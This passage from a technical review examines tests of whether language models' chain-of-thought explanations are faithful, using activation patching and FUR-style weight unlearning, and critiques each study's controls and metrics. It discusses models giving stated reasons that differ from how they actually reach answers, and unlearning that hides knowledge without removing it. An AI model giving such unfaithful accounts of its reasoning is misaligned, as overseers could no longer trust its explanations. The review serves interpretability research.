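CaF = 1 − CD(C_e, C_a)

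where CD is the cosine distance. The score is 1 if the effects have the same pattern across tokens and layers, and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The metric resembles CC-SHAP, which compares input tokens only, but it also compares layers.

They tested Gemma-2 models of three sizes, each in a pre-trained version and an instruction-tuned one (trained further to follow instructions). The tasks were common-sense questions with five options (CoS-E), pairs of sentences that agree or conflict (e-SNLI), and statements that may defy common sense (ComVE), with 100 examples of each. The cells give the pre-trained score and then the instruction-tuned one:

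| Parameters | CoS-E | e-SNLI | ComVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 0.13, 0.25 | 0.08, 0.11 | −0.06, 0.44 |
| 9 billion | 0.18, 0.39 | 0.26, 0.41 | 0.24, 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34, 0.37 | 0.34, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.51 |

Instruction-tuned models scored higher than their pre-trained counterparts in all nine pairs. But only the pre-trained models had worked examples in their prompts (three each), which may explain part of the gap. Yeo and colleagues also report that scores rise with model size. This holds for the pre-trained models, but on two of the three tasks the instruction-tuned model with 27 billion parameters scored slightly below the one with 9 billion.

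### The case against text-level tests

Yeo and colleagues argue that tests which only change text often measure something other than faithfulness. In the version of the word-insertion test they ran, an explanation passes if no inserted word changes the answer. This happened on 10% to 70% of examples with the instruction-tuned models, and they say it reflects how robust a model is, not whether its explanations are faithful.

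Yeo and colleagues also object to tests that use inputs unlike anything a model has seen. CC-SHAP hides many subsets of the input, which leaves strange fragments. Adding random noise to a word's internal representation, a common way to corrupt a run, has a similar problem. On ComVE, the model given noise assigned similar probabilities to both answers, as if it no longer understood the task. Replacing words to make an illogical statement logical moved the probability from one answer to the other. Yeo and colleagues therefore corrupt their runs by replacing words.

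Their direct comparison with Shapley values is weaker evidence. They checked whether each method gave the replaced words more weight than the rest of the statement. Patching did so in nearly 95% of cases, and Shapley values did so far less consistently. But a patching map measures how well restoring each hidden state undoes the replacement, and restoring the replaced word's own hidden state in an early layer undoes it almost directly. Patching would therefore give those words more weight even if it were a poor guide to how the model normally reaches its answer.

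### Whether the same location means the same reasoning

The maps for the answer and the explanation come from the same word replacement, so both tend to show large effects at the replaced words. Yeo and colleagues found this on CoS-E, where the replaced words usually mattered more than the answer option the model chose, especially when it was explaining. Some of the agreement between the maps could therefore come from the replacement itself. A map for a deliberately false explanation of the same answer would test this. If it agrees with the answer's map about as well, the metric isn't measuring whether the explanation is true.

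A hidden state also holds thousands of numbers and can carry many pieces of information at once. The model might use the hidden state at "refracts" to choose eyeglasses because they bend light, then use other information in the same hidden state to write that it chose them because they are the most familiar object. The locations would match even though the stated reason was false. As with CC-SHAP, the formula does not depend on what the explanation means.

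The cosine distance also ignores the size of the effects. If three hidden states have effects of 0.40, 0.20 and 0 on the answer, and 0.04, 0.02 and 0 on the explanation, the score is a perfect 1. Yeo and colleagues chose this because the two maps can have very different ranges, but it means the score can be high even when the effects are tiny.

A mismatch is also ambiguous, because writing a sentence requires grammar and word choice that picking an option doesn't. The score is best read as a measure of whether the answer and the explanation use the same parts of the model's computation. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

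### Moving reasoning into a run without it

Patching can also test whether a chain of thought carries information that helps produce the answer. The experimenter copies activations from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, did this with features from sparse autoencoders. Where Wang and colleagues removed features, they transferred them. They used two small Pythia models on school maths problems and measured the change in the log probability of the right answer:

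Δ log P = log P_patched(answer) − log P_baseline(answer)

In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, transferring 20 features usually made the right answer more likely. In the 70-million-parameter model, the effect was erratic, and transferring more features often made the right answer less likely. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in large enough models.

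The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the models never wrote any reasoning. In the "reasoning" condition, the prompt contained three worked examples before the problem, and the researchers took the features from the last token of the prompt. They therefore transferred the effect of having read worked examples. In the larger model, features chosen at random often helped more than those that differed most between the conditions. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is widely spread, but some of the gain may have come from passing the activations through the autoencoder, which only approximately rebuilds them. The experiment also used only two models, too few to tell whether size caused the difference.

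Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used reasoning that the models had written themselves. They copied the hidden state of a single token in the chain to the end of a prompt that asked for a direct answer to the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the school maths problems without reasoning and 84.6% with it. For 99.5% of the problems, copying the hidden state of at least one token led to the right answer. These included nearly all the problems where the original chain had ended in a wrong answer.

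That figure is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers could try nearly 3,000 patches on a typical problem. Individual patches worked 18% to 33% of the time, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the successful hidden states with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% of the patches still gave the right answer.

Many successful patches also made the model write out its reasoning again, despite the instruction not to. Outputs with full written reasoning were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for bare answers. So a hidden state from the chain often helped by getting the model to work through the problem, rather than just supplying the solution. Hidden states from early in the chain worked best, which fits this reading.

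*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), a follow-up, extended the patching to 25 tasks. On average, 17% of the hidden states from Llama's reasoning led to the right answer, as did 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B's. For each question, the researchers then used the hidden states that worked and those that failed to compute one direction, and turned the last hidden state of the direct-answer run towards it. Llama's mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with full reasoning.

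Sorting the hidden states required the right answers, so the direction may partly encode the answer itself. Averaging the directions over a task removed the benefit, leaving accuracy at 46%. The 85% therefore doesn't mean the model had solved those questions before it wrote anything.

### The same step can pass or fail

A stricter test is to predict exactly which answer a patch should produce. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3 models lists of facts about made-up words and asked questions that required chaining two to six of the facts. The models wrote down each intermediate word. The researchers replaced the hidden states at one of those words with those from a run in which that step had a different result, then checked whether the model gave the answer that followed from the new result.

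Patching a written step at layer 8 of Qwen3-4B worked 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for random positions. Patching the original fact in the prompt worked 83% of the time, so the written steps had nearly as much influence as the facts behind them. By layer 20 of 36, patching a step had no effect, probably because the model had already moved the step's information to later tokens in earlier layers.

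Editing the same steps in the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text-edit scores overstate faithfulness and are upper bounds on it. But a text edit changes the word at every layer, while the patch changes it at only one and leaves the original word in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. The patch should therefore have a smaller effect even if the model relies fully on the step.

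In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found the opposite gap when they had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in writing. To add 111 and 435, for example, the model first reaches 511, then writes 511 + 30 = 541. They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641. When they edited the text, the model followed the changed number only 21.1% of the time. When they made the same change by patching activations somewhere in layers 5 to 19, the model usually followed it. Patches in earlier or later layers usually left the original sum in place.

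Kang and colleagues suspected that the early layers register the inconsistency and that the model then draws less on the suspicious number. They tested this by controlling the attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each earlier token. They kept the edit in the text and fixed the weights to a pattern recorded from other additions:

| Attention pattern | Model follows the edited number |
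| --- | --- |
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from additions with an edit | 14.7% |
| Fixed, from additions without an edit | 73.3% |

Fixing the attention didn't by itself make the model follow the edit, as the middle row shows. The model followed the edit when the fixed attention pattern came from undisturbed runs. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the written number and that the edit itself made the model rely on it less. In another check, the researchers changed both copies of 511 so that they matched, and the model followed the change every time.

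An experimenter would have called this step largely unfaithful after only editing the text, but faithful after only patching the middle layers. The result comes from one step of one simple task, and most other steps showed a weaker pattern, but it still refutes the idea that text edits always give an upper bound. The two studies may differ because a sum is easy to check against the rest of the chain, whereas checking a made-up word requires going back to a list of facts.

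The choice of task and replacement values can matter even more than the layer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the hidden states at the reasoning tokens with ones from a run without reasoning, and did the same at random other tokens as a control. At each layer, their score is

CMI = (Δ_reasoning − Δ_control) / (Δ_reasoning + Δ_control)

where Δ is the fall in the answer's log probability. They set the score to zero if it is negative or if both falls are tiny. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.5.

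Qwen3-4B's score averaged zero across its layers on 20 yes-or-no questions, although the same model's written steps determined its answer about three-quarters of the time in the made-up-word task. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low score at one layer doesn't rule out that the model read the reasoning at an earlier one. Their results table also has identical entries for two models, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

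### Unnatural states, backup routes and shared work

Patching is meant to avoid the strange inputs that text edits can create, but it can create strange internal states. A patched run combines values from two texts, and those values may never occur together when the model reads either one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push a network's internal values outside their normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also change the network's behaviour in ways that don't reflect how it normally works. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an intervention activated a dormant pathway, so that a value with no role in normal runs appeared to be a cause.

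The opposite error occurs when another part of the model compensates for the disabled component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer can cause another to contribute more. Suppose a component adds 3 points to an answer's score, and a backup adds 2 points once that component is removed. Removing the component lowers the score by only 1 point, so the experiment understates its role. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in models of many sizes and families, though it rarely made up for the whole loss.

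*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of this apparent repair comes from components that already counteract others in the intact model, rather than from a backup switching on. If one component adds 3 points to the score and another responds by subtracting 2, removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the score again falls by 1. Either way, the measured drop is smaller than the component's own contribution.

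Patching one value at a time can also miss effects that many components produce together. Dura and colleagues looked for the effect of written reasoning in Qwen2.5-0.5B's attention heads, which move information between tokens. Transferring the output of any single head from a run with reasoning to one without it made no meaningful difference. Transferring the outputs of a selected set of heads together moved the model's output towards what it had been with reasoning, but inserting random values did not. Values from a different maths problem had a weaker effect in the same direction, so part of what the heads carried was not specific to the problem.

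### Faithful with respect to which interventions?

One reply to conflicting results is to stop asking whether an explanation is faithful without further qualification. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, define faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. Their definition covers attributions, which give each input word or internal concept a score for its influence on the output. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

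- **Agreement.** The scores predict what each intervention in the family will do, to within the tolerance: |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the output's raw score and Δ̂ the predicted one.
- **Validity.** The model's training included the kind of altered state that the interventions create.

Suppose an attribution predicts that blanking out "refracts" will lower the score for "eyeglasses" by 2.0, and the score falls by 1.8. The difference is within a tolerance of 0.3, so the prediction agrees with the result. The test is valid if the model was trained on texts with blanked-out words, as the company's own model was.

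On this definition, the results from GPT-OSS-20B don't contradict one another. Editing the text, patching layer 10 and fixing the attention are different interventions, and an explanation may predict the effects of one but not the others. Anyone reporting a result would have to say which intervention they used, which would improve on much current practice.

The definition is harder to apply to written explanations. An explanation such as "Because their lenses bend light" doesn't give a number for Δ̂, so someone has to decide what it predicts. Most activation patching would also fail the validity condition, because developers don't normally train models on hidden states spliced together from two runs. A developer can also choose a narrow family of interventions that its model handles well, which would make a claim of faithfulness less useful.

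A valid intervention can still make the model work differently than it normally would. Kang and colleagues point out that text written by people contains small errors, so models learn to cope with them. Training therefore arguably prepared GPT-OSS-20B for a wrong digit in a sum, which may be why the model stopped relying on the edited number.

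## Tests that erase a reasoning step from the model's weights

Deleting a reasoning step from the text leaves the underlying knowledge in the model's weights, so the model can still use it to reach the same answer. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* argues that a proper test must also remove that knowledge by changing the weights.

A test of this kind measures parametric faithfulness, which here means that a written step matches knowledge the model uses to answer. Tutek and colleagues call their test FUR, for "faithfulness by unlearning reasoning steps".

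FUR uses the model's direct answer, so the model can't copy the missing fact from its own written reasoning. It measures explanatory faithfulness, and it can't measure dependence on the written reasoning because the model hasn't written any. Reasoning that came after the model had settled on an answer can therefore pass, and Tutek and colleagues think it should, since it may still be a true account of how the model got there.

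### How FUR unlearns a step

For each question, the method goes as follows:

1. **Ask twice.** Get a direct answer and an answer with a chain of thought. Keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. **Split the chain into sentences.** Each sentence is a step. Drop any step with fewer than two content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers).
3. **Unlearn one step.** Train a copy of the model to make that step's content words less likely in the places where they occurred. This takes five rounds of one update each.
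4. **Ask for the direct answer again.** See whether it has changed.
5. **Start afresh.** Go back to the original weights and repeat with the next step.

Tutek and colleagues unlearned only the content words of a step because, when they unlearned every word, the model often lost its ability to write reasoning at all, not just the knowledge in that step.

FUR also limits which weights can change. Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately using a series of matrices. In every layer, FUR updates only the matrix that produces the block's output.

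### The loss that pushes a step's probability down

Ordinary training makes a text more likely, so the obvious way to unlearn it is to run the training backwards. This is gradient ascent, which minimizes

L_GA = average of log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to text y after context x. The trouble is that this loss has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that models trained this way soon lost their general abilities and began to write gibberish. They traced the collapse to the fact that gradient ascent keeps pushing about as hard on a text that the model has already all but stopped producing.

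Their alternative comes from preference training, in which a model sees a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and learns to favour the preferred one. Unlearning supplies only a rejected response, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the term for the preferred one. That gives the negative preference optimization loss:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log [1 + (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^β]

Here π₀ is the original model, which stays fixed, and β is a positive number the experimenter chooses. In FUR, y is a content word from the step, and x is the question and everything written before that word.

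One can see how the loss works by differentiating it. Write ρ for the ratio π/π₀. The gradient is the same as for gradient ascent, multiplied by

w = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

At the start, ρ and w are both 1, so training begins exactly like gradient ascent. As the word becomes less likely, w shrinks towards zero and training stops lowering the word's probability. If β is 1, a word that has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability has a w of about 0.02.

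FUR sets β to 0.1, however, and w is then still 0.77 for the same word. Over five updates, the method therefore behaves much like plain gradient ascent. What keeps the model intact is presumably the small number of updates, together with a second term in the loss:

L = L_NPO + average of KL(π ‖ π₀) over the retained text

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the same words as before. The retained text is four randomly chosen steps from other questions in the same dataset.

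### Four measurements and a worked case

Two of FUR's measurements check the unlearning. Efficacy is the relative fall in the step's own probability (scaled for its length):

E = (p_before − p_after) / p_before

Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the dataset to which the model still gives the same direct answer. Low specificity means the training damaged more than its target.

The other two measure faithfulness. For each step, ff-soft is how much the probability of the original answer falls when that step is unlearned. A chain's ff-hard score is 1 if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the direct answer, and 0 otherwise. Averaging ff-hard over a dataset gives the percentage of chains that count as faithful.

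Suppose a model gives "eyeglasses" a probability of 0.70 as a direct answer, and an experimenter unlearns each of the three steps in turn:

| Step unlearned | Step's probability | Efficacy | Specificity | "Eyeglasses" afterwards | ff-soft | Top answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Refract means to bend light | 0.50 → 0.30 | 40% | 19 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Eyeglasses |
| 2. Which object bends light? | 0.40 → 0.32 | 20% | 20 of 20 | 0.72 | −0.02 | Eyeglasses |
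| 3. Eyeglasses do | 0.60 → 0.24 | 60% | 19 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Mirrors |

The chain's ff-hard is 1 because unlearning step 3 changed the answer to mirrors. That score doesn't reflect the effect of step 1, even though unlearning it lowered the original answer's probability by 25 percentage points. Step 2 has a slightly negative ff-soft because the original answer became more likely without it.

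The example also shows a weakness of the test. Step 3 only states the conclusion, so unlearning it trains the model not to write "eyeglasses" after this question. It would not be surprising if the model then stopped choosing eyeglasses. Unlearning step 1 tests the reasoning better, because the definition of "refract" doesn't mention any of the options.

### How often the answer changes

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using about 250 questions from each. ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA cover school science, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and the last set involves judging whether statements about sports are plausible.

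They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, on 30 questions for each model and dataset. They chose the rate with the highest efficacy that kept specificity at about 95%, so on average no more than one of the 20 unrelated answers could change. At these settings, efficacy ranged from 11% to 72%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

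Each cell below gives the percentage of questions on which unlearning a step changed the answer, and then the percentage on which inserting a mistake into the written reasoning did:

| Dataset | LLaMA-3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6, 16.2 | 64.4, 31.1 | 40.0, 31.6 | 39.1, 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.3, 18.0 | 68.6, 45.9 | 60.0, 35.7 | 46.2, 38.5 |
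| TruthfulQA | 68.5, 25.0 | 85.7, 32.9 | 44.4, 30.3 | 29.1, 31.9 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7, 32.3 | 71.0, 48.3 | 48.2, 30.2 | 22.2, 49.7 |
| Sports | 29.3, 30.0 | 64.9, 65.5 | 45.3, 36.8 | 54.0, 52.2 |

Unlearning changed more answers than inserted mistakes did in 15 of the 20 pairs. Tutek and colleagues suggest that contextual tests may therefore underestimate how faithful chains of thought are, as one would expect if models often recover a corrupted fact from their weights.

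They regard a changed answer as good evidence that the step was faithful. They treat an unchanged answer as inconclusive, because the step may be unfaithful, the unlearning may have failed, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer. On this view the percentages are lower bounds, and better unlearning would show more chains to be faithful. Phi-3's results partly fit this, because its two lowest rates were on StrategyQA and TruthfulQA, where its unlearning efficacy was also lowest (19% and 11%).

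But a rate is a lower bound only if erasing the reasoning step caused the changes it counts. If unlearning sometimes changes an answer for another reason, the rate can be too high as well as too low.

### Stronger unlearning also does more damage

Across combinations of model, dataset and learning rate, Tutek and colleagues found that the more thoroughly they erased the steps (measured by efficacy), the more often the answers changed, with a correlation of 0.889. They took this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful.

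The learning rate offers another explanation. These are their tuning results for LLaMA-3 8B on StrategyQA:

| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000005 | 16% | 98% | 10% |
| 0.00001 | 39% | 95% | 33% |
| 0.00003 | 70% | 79% | 87% |
| 0.0001 | 81% | 60% | 97% |

A higher learning rate erased more of the step, but it also changed the answers to more unrelated questions. At the highest rate, unlearning a single sentence changed 40% of those answers. The learning rate thus raises both efficacy and damage. Since damage alone would make answers change more often, the correlation would probably be high even if few of the chains were faithful. Tutek and colleagues acknowledge that stronger unlearning harms the model, so they capped it for their main results.

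Tutek and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote after unlearning. For cases where the direct answer and the reasoned answer had both changed to the same new option, they used GPT-4o mini to check whether the old and new chains supported different answers. It classified them as supporting different answers in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the unlearned steps were part of how the models reasoned internally.

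The result is too weak to support that conclusion. In these cases the model had just reasoned its way to a new answer, so one would expect its chain of thought to support that answer. The result does show that the change usually went beyond the choice of answer letter, but not that losing the particular fact caused it.

The correlation between ff-soft and people's ratings of how well a step supports the answer is weak, at 0.15. Only one person rated each step, so the ratings are noisy, and ff-soft is noisy too if unlearning does accidental damage. Noise in either measurement weakens the correlation, so the true correlation between people's judgements and the model's use of a step may be somewhat higher.

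### Unlearning a sentence that has nothing to do with the question

Mitsuhashi and colleagues measured the accidental damage directly by repeating the procedure with the wrong target. They used two controls:

- **Irrelevant step.** Replace the step with one from another question, of similar length and with as few content words in common as possible, and unlearn that.
- **Shuffled words.** Put the step's own words in random order and unlearn the result. This keeps the vocabulary but breaks up the statement.

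If FUR works as intended, unlearning an irrelevant step should almost never change the model's answer. For the eyeglasses question, unlearning "Eyeglasses (A) are a great example of an object that refracts light" changed the answer, which is consistent with the method working. But the answer also changed when the researchers replaced that step with an irrelevant sentence, about something taking years or even decades to decompose naturally, and unlearned that instead.

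This was common. The table gives the average percentage of questions on which the answer changed, across ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, StrategyQA and the sports questions:

| Model | Real step | Irrelevant step | Shuffled words | Real minus irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 14.2 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 22.8 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 1.9 |

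In the control, erasing an irrelevant sentence from the 8B model changed the answer about 60% as often as erasing the real step did. The control is unlikely to have erased the real step by accident, because its efficacy against that step was only 11% of the original method's. Specificity also mostly stayed above 95%, so by FUR's own check the model appeared undamaged.

That check probably misses the damage because it uses 20 other questions. The controls replace a step in the chain for the question under test, so the model is trained on text that comes right after that question. This would plausibly harm its answer to that question more than its answers to the others.

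The controls also changed what the models wrote. The 8B model's new chains had a word-overlap score of 0.35 with its old ones after it unlearned a real step, and 0.48 after it unlearned an irrelevant one, on a measure where identical texts score 1. A rewritten chain is therefore weak evidence that the model lost the knowledge in the step.

These results change the comparison with inserted mistakes. For LLaMA-3 8B on ARC-Challenge, Mitsuhashi and colleagues' own run of FUR changed 40.6% of answers, and the irrelevant step changed 22.3%, which leaves 18.3 points. Text edits cause accidental changes too, but apparently far fewer. When Tutek and colleagues paraphrased this model's reasoning without changing its meaning, only 2.6% of its answers changed. Taking that off the 16.2% for inserted mistakes leaves 13.6 points. The advantage of unlearning shrinks from about 23 points to about five. (The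 paraphrasing test alters each chain only once, while the mistake test tries every step, so 2.6% is probably too low for a fair comparison.)

The controls also matter for later studies. Zaman and Srivastava applied FUR to chains classified as unfaithful by a hint test. With Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer, for every task and type of hint. But in Mitsuhashi and colleagues' experiments, unlearning irrelevant sentences changed 45.6% of the same model's answers. The two studies used different prompts, so one can't subtract the second figure from the first, but without a control it is hard to tell how many of Zaman and Srivastava's chains really passed.

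### The largest model

In the 70B model, erasing the real step changed hardly more answers than the controls did. On StrategyQA it changed fewer, 25.0% against 29.7% for both controls. Mitsuhashi and colleagues hypothesize that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, so losing one piece of knowledge matters less, but they leave this for others to test.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues used the 8B model's learning rates for the 70B model instead of tuning new ones, so the 70B model may simply have unlearned less. The best rate can differ a great deal between models. Phi-3, for example, needed rates five to ten times higher than LLaMA-3 8B. Mitsuhashi and colleagues say that their checks of efficacy and specificity are evidence against too much or too little unlearning. Even so, the 70B model would need a run with tuned rates before anyone could conclude that the reasoning of large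 models is less faithful.

Still, the uncorrected score is misleading on its own, because anyone who saw only the 22.8% would have concluded that more than a fifth of the 70B model's chains were faithful.

### Why longer chains score higher

A chain passes ff-hard if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer, so a longer chain has more chances to pass by accident. If each step has a probability q of changing the answer by accident, and the steps are independent, the probability that at least one of n steps does so is

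1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5%, a chain with no faithful steps would count as faithful 5% of the time if it has one step, 14% if it has three and 40% if it has ten. A q of 5% is plausible, because a specificity of 95% allows each round of unlearning to change one unrelated answer in 20.

The actual rule is even more lenient. According to Mitsuhashi and colleagues, a chain passes if the answer changes after any of the five updates for any step. A ten-step chain therefore has 50 chances to pass, although the five updates for one step build on each other and will mostly give the same result.

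Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that the share of chains that passed rose with the number of steps, and rose similarly for the controls. Without the controls, readers might have concluded that models reason more faithfully on questions that need more steps.

Chain length also complicates comparisons between models. In Tutek and colleagues' runs on these four datasets, LLaMA-3 8B wrote about four steps per question, while Llama 3.2 3B wrote more than seven. If accidental changes were independent across steps, the control rates of 22.1% for the 8B model and 45.6% for the 3B model would correspond to about 6% and 8% per step. Much of the difference in control rates could then come from the 3B model's longer chains.

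In practice, the changes aren't independent and are concentrated in certain questions. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning a single step changed LLaMA-3 8B's answer 19.8% of the time. With about four steps per question, independent changes would have altered the answer to about 60% of the questions at least once, but only 39.6% were affected.

Those questions may have faithful chains, or the model may have been undecided on them. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.40 and another 0.38, almost any disturbance can reverse their order. In a small trial, Tutek and colleagues used a form of training that adjusts fewer parameters, and varied how many it adjusted. Llama 3.2 3B's answers changed on the same questions each time. They took this as a sign that the targeted knowledge takes up little room in the weights, but easily reversed answers would produce the same pattern. Checking whether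 the changes occur mainly where the top two options were close would help distinguish the two explanations.

Sun and colleagues remove the advantage of longer chains by scoring each chain by the share of its steps whose unlearning changes the answer. The eyeglasses chain in the worked case would score 1/3. If unlearning changes the answer by accident for 5% of steps, this adds about 0.05 to the score on average, whether the chain has three steps or ten.

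The share has the opposite fault. A chain with one decisive step scores 1/3 if it has three steps and 1/10 if it has ten, so a model loses points for writing out background it didn't strictly need. Neither score distinguishes a long, careful explanation from a padded one.

### What subtracting the control repairs

Mitsuhashi and colleagues propose reporting the rate for real steps minus the rate for a control. For the 8B model this is 36.3 − 22.1 = 14.2 points. Long chains and easily disturbed weights raise both rates, so the subtraction removes much of the advantage they give a model.

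It shouldn't be read as the percentage of faithful chains, however. A question's answer counts as changed only once, so a real effect doesn't show up in the total if an accident would have changed the answer anyway. If C is the control rate, F the rate for real steps, and accidents strike independently of real effects, the share of questions with a real effect is

(F − C) / (1 − C)

This gives 18% for the 8B model instead of 14%, and 40% for the 3B model instead of 22%. For the 70B model it makes almost no difference (2.4% instead of 1.9%). If accidents and real effects both tend to occur on the same fragile questions, this formula doesn't hold either. The three models rank in the same order either way, but the size of the gaps depends on an untested assumption.

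The control may also disturb the weights by a different amount than the real step does. Gradient ascent changes the weights more for a surprising word than for a predictable one, because the gradient for a word with probability p is roughly proportional to 1 − p. In the middle of reasoning about light, a sentence about decomposition is much more surprising than the model's own next step. Unlearning the irrelevant sentence could therefore do more damage than unlearning the real one, in which case subtracting its effect would overcorrect. This might help explain the negative result on StrategyQA. Mitsuhashi and colleagues recognize that some sentences may change the weights more than others, but they matched their controls only for length. A better control would match the size of the weight change.

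A model can often work out what a sentence meant after its words have been shuffled, so unlearning the shuffled version as a control may remove some of the real knowledge. Subtracting that control then removes part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. But this control guards better against the possibility that the model has only become reluctant to use words such as "eyeglasses". For the 8B model, the difference was 11.6 points with this control, so some effect seems to remain beyond the vocabulary.

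The subtraction also works only for averages, so it can't be used to determine whether the change on one particular question was real. The eyeglasses question counts as changed under both conditions, so it adds nothing to the difference, but its chain may still have been faithful. To test a single chain, an experimenter could unlearn many irrelevant sentences for the same question, one at a time, and check whether unlearning the reasoning step lowers the answer's probability more than unlearning nearly all of them does. This test would suit ff-soft better than ff-hard, because ff-soft measures how far the probability fell.

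No control can identify the faithful steps that the test misses because the unlearning failed or the model had another way to reach the answer.

### Knowledge that the training hides instead of erasing

Efficacy measures how much less likely the model is to write a step, not how much of the underlying knowledge it has lost. LLaMA-3 8B's average efficacy on ARC-Challenge was 43%, so on average, steps kept more than half of their probability. Even if the model never writes a step again, the knowledge behind it could remain in the model in a form that still affects the answer.

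Research on unlearning for other purposes shows that this is a real concern. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures of whether a model has lost a piece of knowledge. One based on activation patching scored 0.971 at distinguishing models with the knowledge from models without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A measure of how similarly two models represent the same data scored only 0.648, because unlearning can rearrange a model's internal representations without removing what they contain. The best output-only measure scored 0.947, but it became unreliable when the models had some further training on the erased material.

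FUR's efficacy metric also measures outputs. Patching activations after unlearning could show whether "refract means to bend light" is still recoverable inside the model. If it is, an unchanged answer shouldn't count against the explanation.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies how models behave after unlearning a whole field of hazardous knowledge. One method trained models to say they didn't know, but the models could still pick many of the right answers from a list, so the training had masked the knowledge. Another, negative preference optimization, left a model producing strings of repeated, meaningless tokens when asked about a withdrawn painkiller.

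Their results for multiple-choice questions are the most relevant to FUR. They added "I don't know" as an extra option, and models trained with gradient ascent or similar methods (including negative preference optimization) chose it very often. But the models also often chose "I like the weather in California" when it replaced "I don't know" in the same position. The rate fell towards chance when the researchers shuffled the options, so the models had been picking a position on the list regardless of the option there.

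The training in that study was much heavier than FUR's five updates on one sentence, and it badly damaged the models' other abilities, so the same behaviour may be rare in FUR. But FUR reads the model's answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so a changed letter could reflect either a new belief about mirrors or a new preference for the letter "B". Experimenters could tell which by reordering the options after unlearning and checking whether the model still chooses "mirrors" or still chooses "B".

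### Several routes to one answer

A model may know more than one fact that leads to the answer "eyeglasses". It could reason that refraction means bending light and that lenses bend light. It could also have learned from many school worksheets that glasses are the standard example of refraction. If it normally uses both, unlearning only one may not change the answer, and FUR would classify the explanation as unfaithful even though it states a reason the model used.

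The same problem arises with the hiring model that accepts a CV for either of two keywords, except that here nobody can list the alternatives in advance. The chain shows one route to the answer, and the other may not appear in the text. Unlearning all the steps of the chain together would detect cases where the model can replace any one of them but not all. It wouldn't remove the worksheet route unless the chain mentioned it, and unlearning more text at once would do more accidental damage.

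How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know whether the model has the stated reason at all needs a test that credits partial influence, so a modest ff-soft is more useful to them than an unchanged answer. But the unchanged answer is important to someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by correcting the stated reason, because it shows that the correction wouldn't be enough.

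### Questions and influences that the test can't reach

Tutek and colleagues apply FUR only to questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, because it is plausible only in those cases that the model reasons the same way both times. Matching answers don't prove that it does. A model could recall the eyeglasses example when answering directly, work from the definition when writing out its steps, and reach the same answer.

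The condition also excludes every question on which the written reasoning changed the answer, which is where the reasoning matters most. The loss is moderate on multiple-choice science questions, because models give the same answer to most of them with or without written reasoning. It would be severe in mathematics. In the patching experiments by Mehrafarin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B solved about a tenth as many school maths problems directly as it did with written reasoning, so FUR could cover at most about a tenth of the problems that the model solves by reasoning. Another reason Tutek and colleagues avoided arithmetic is that facts are easier to unlearn than procedures.

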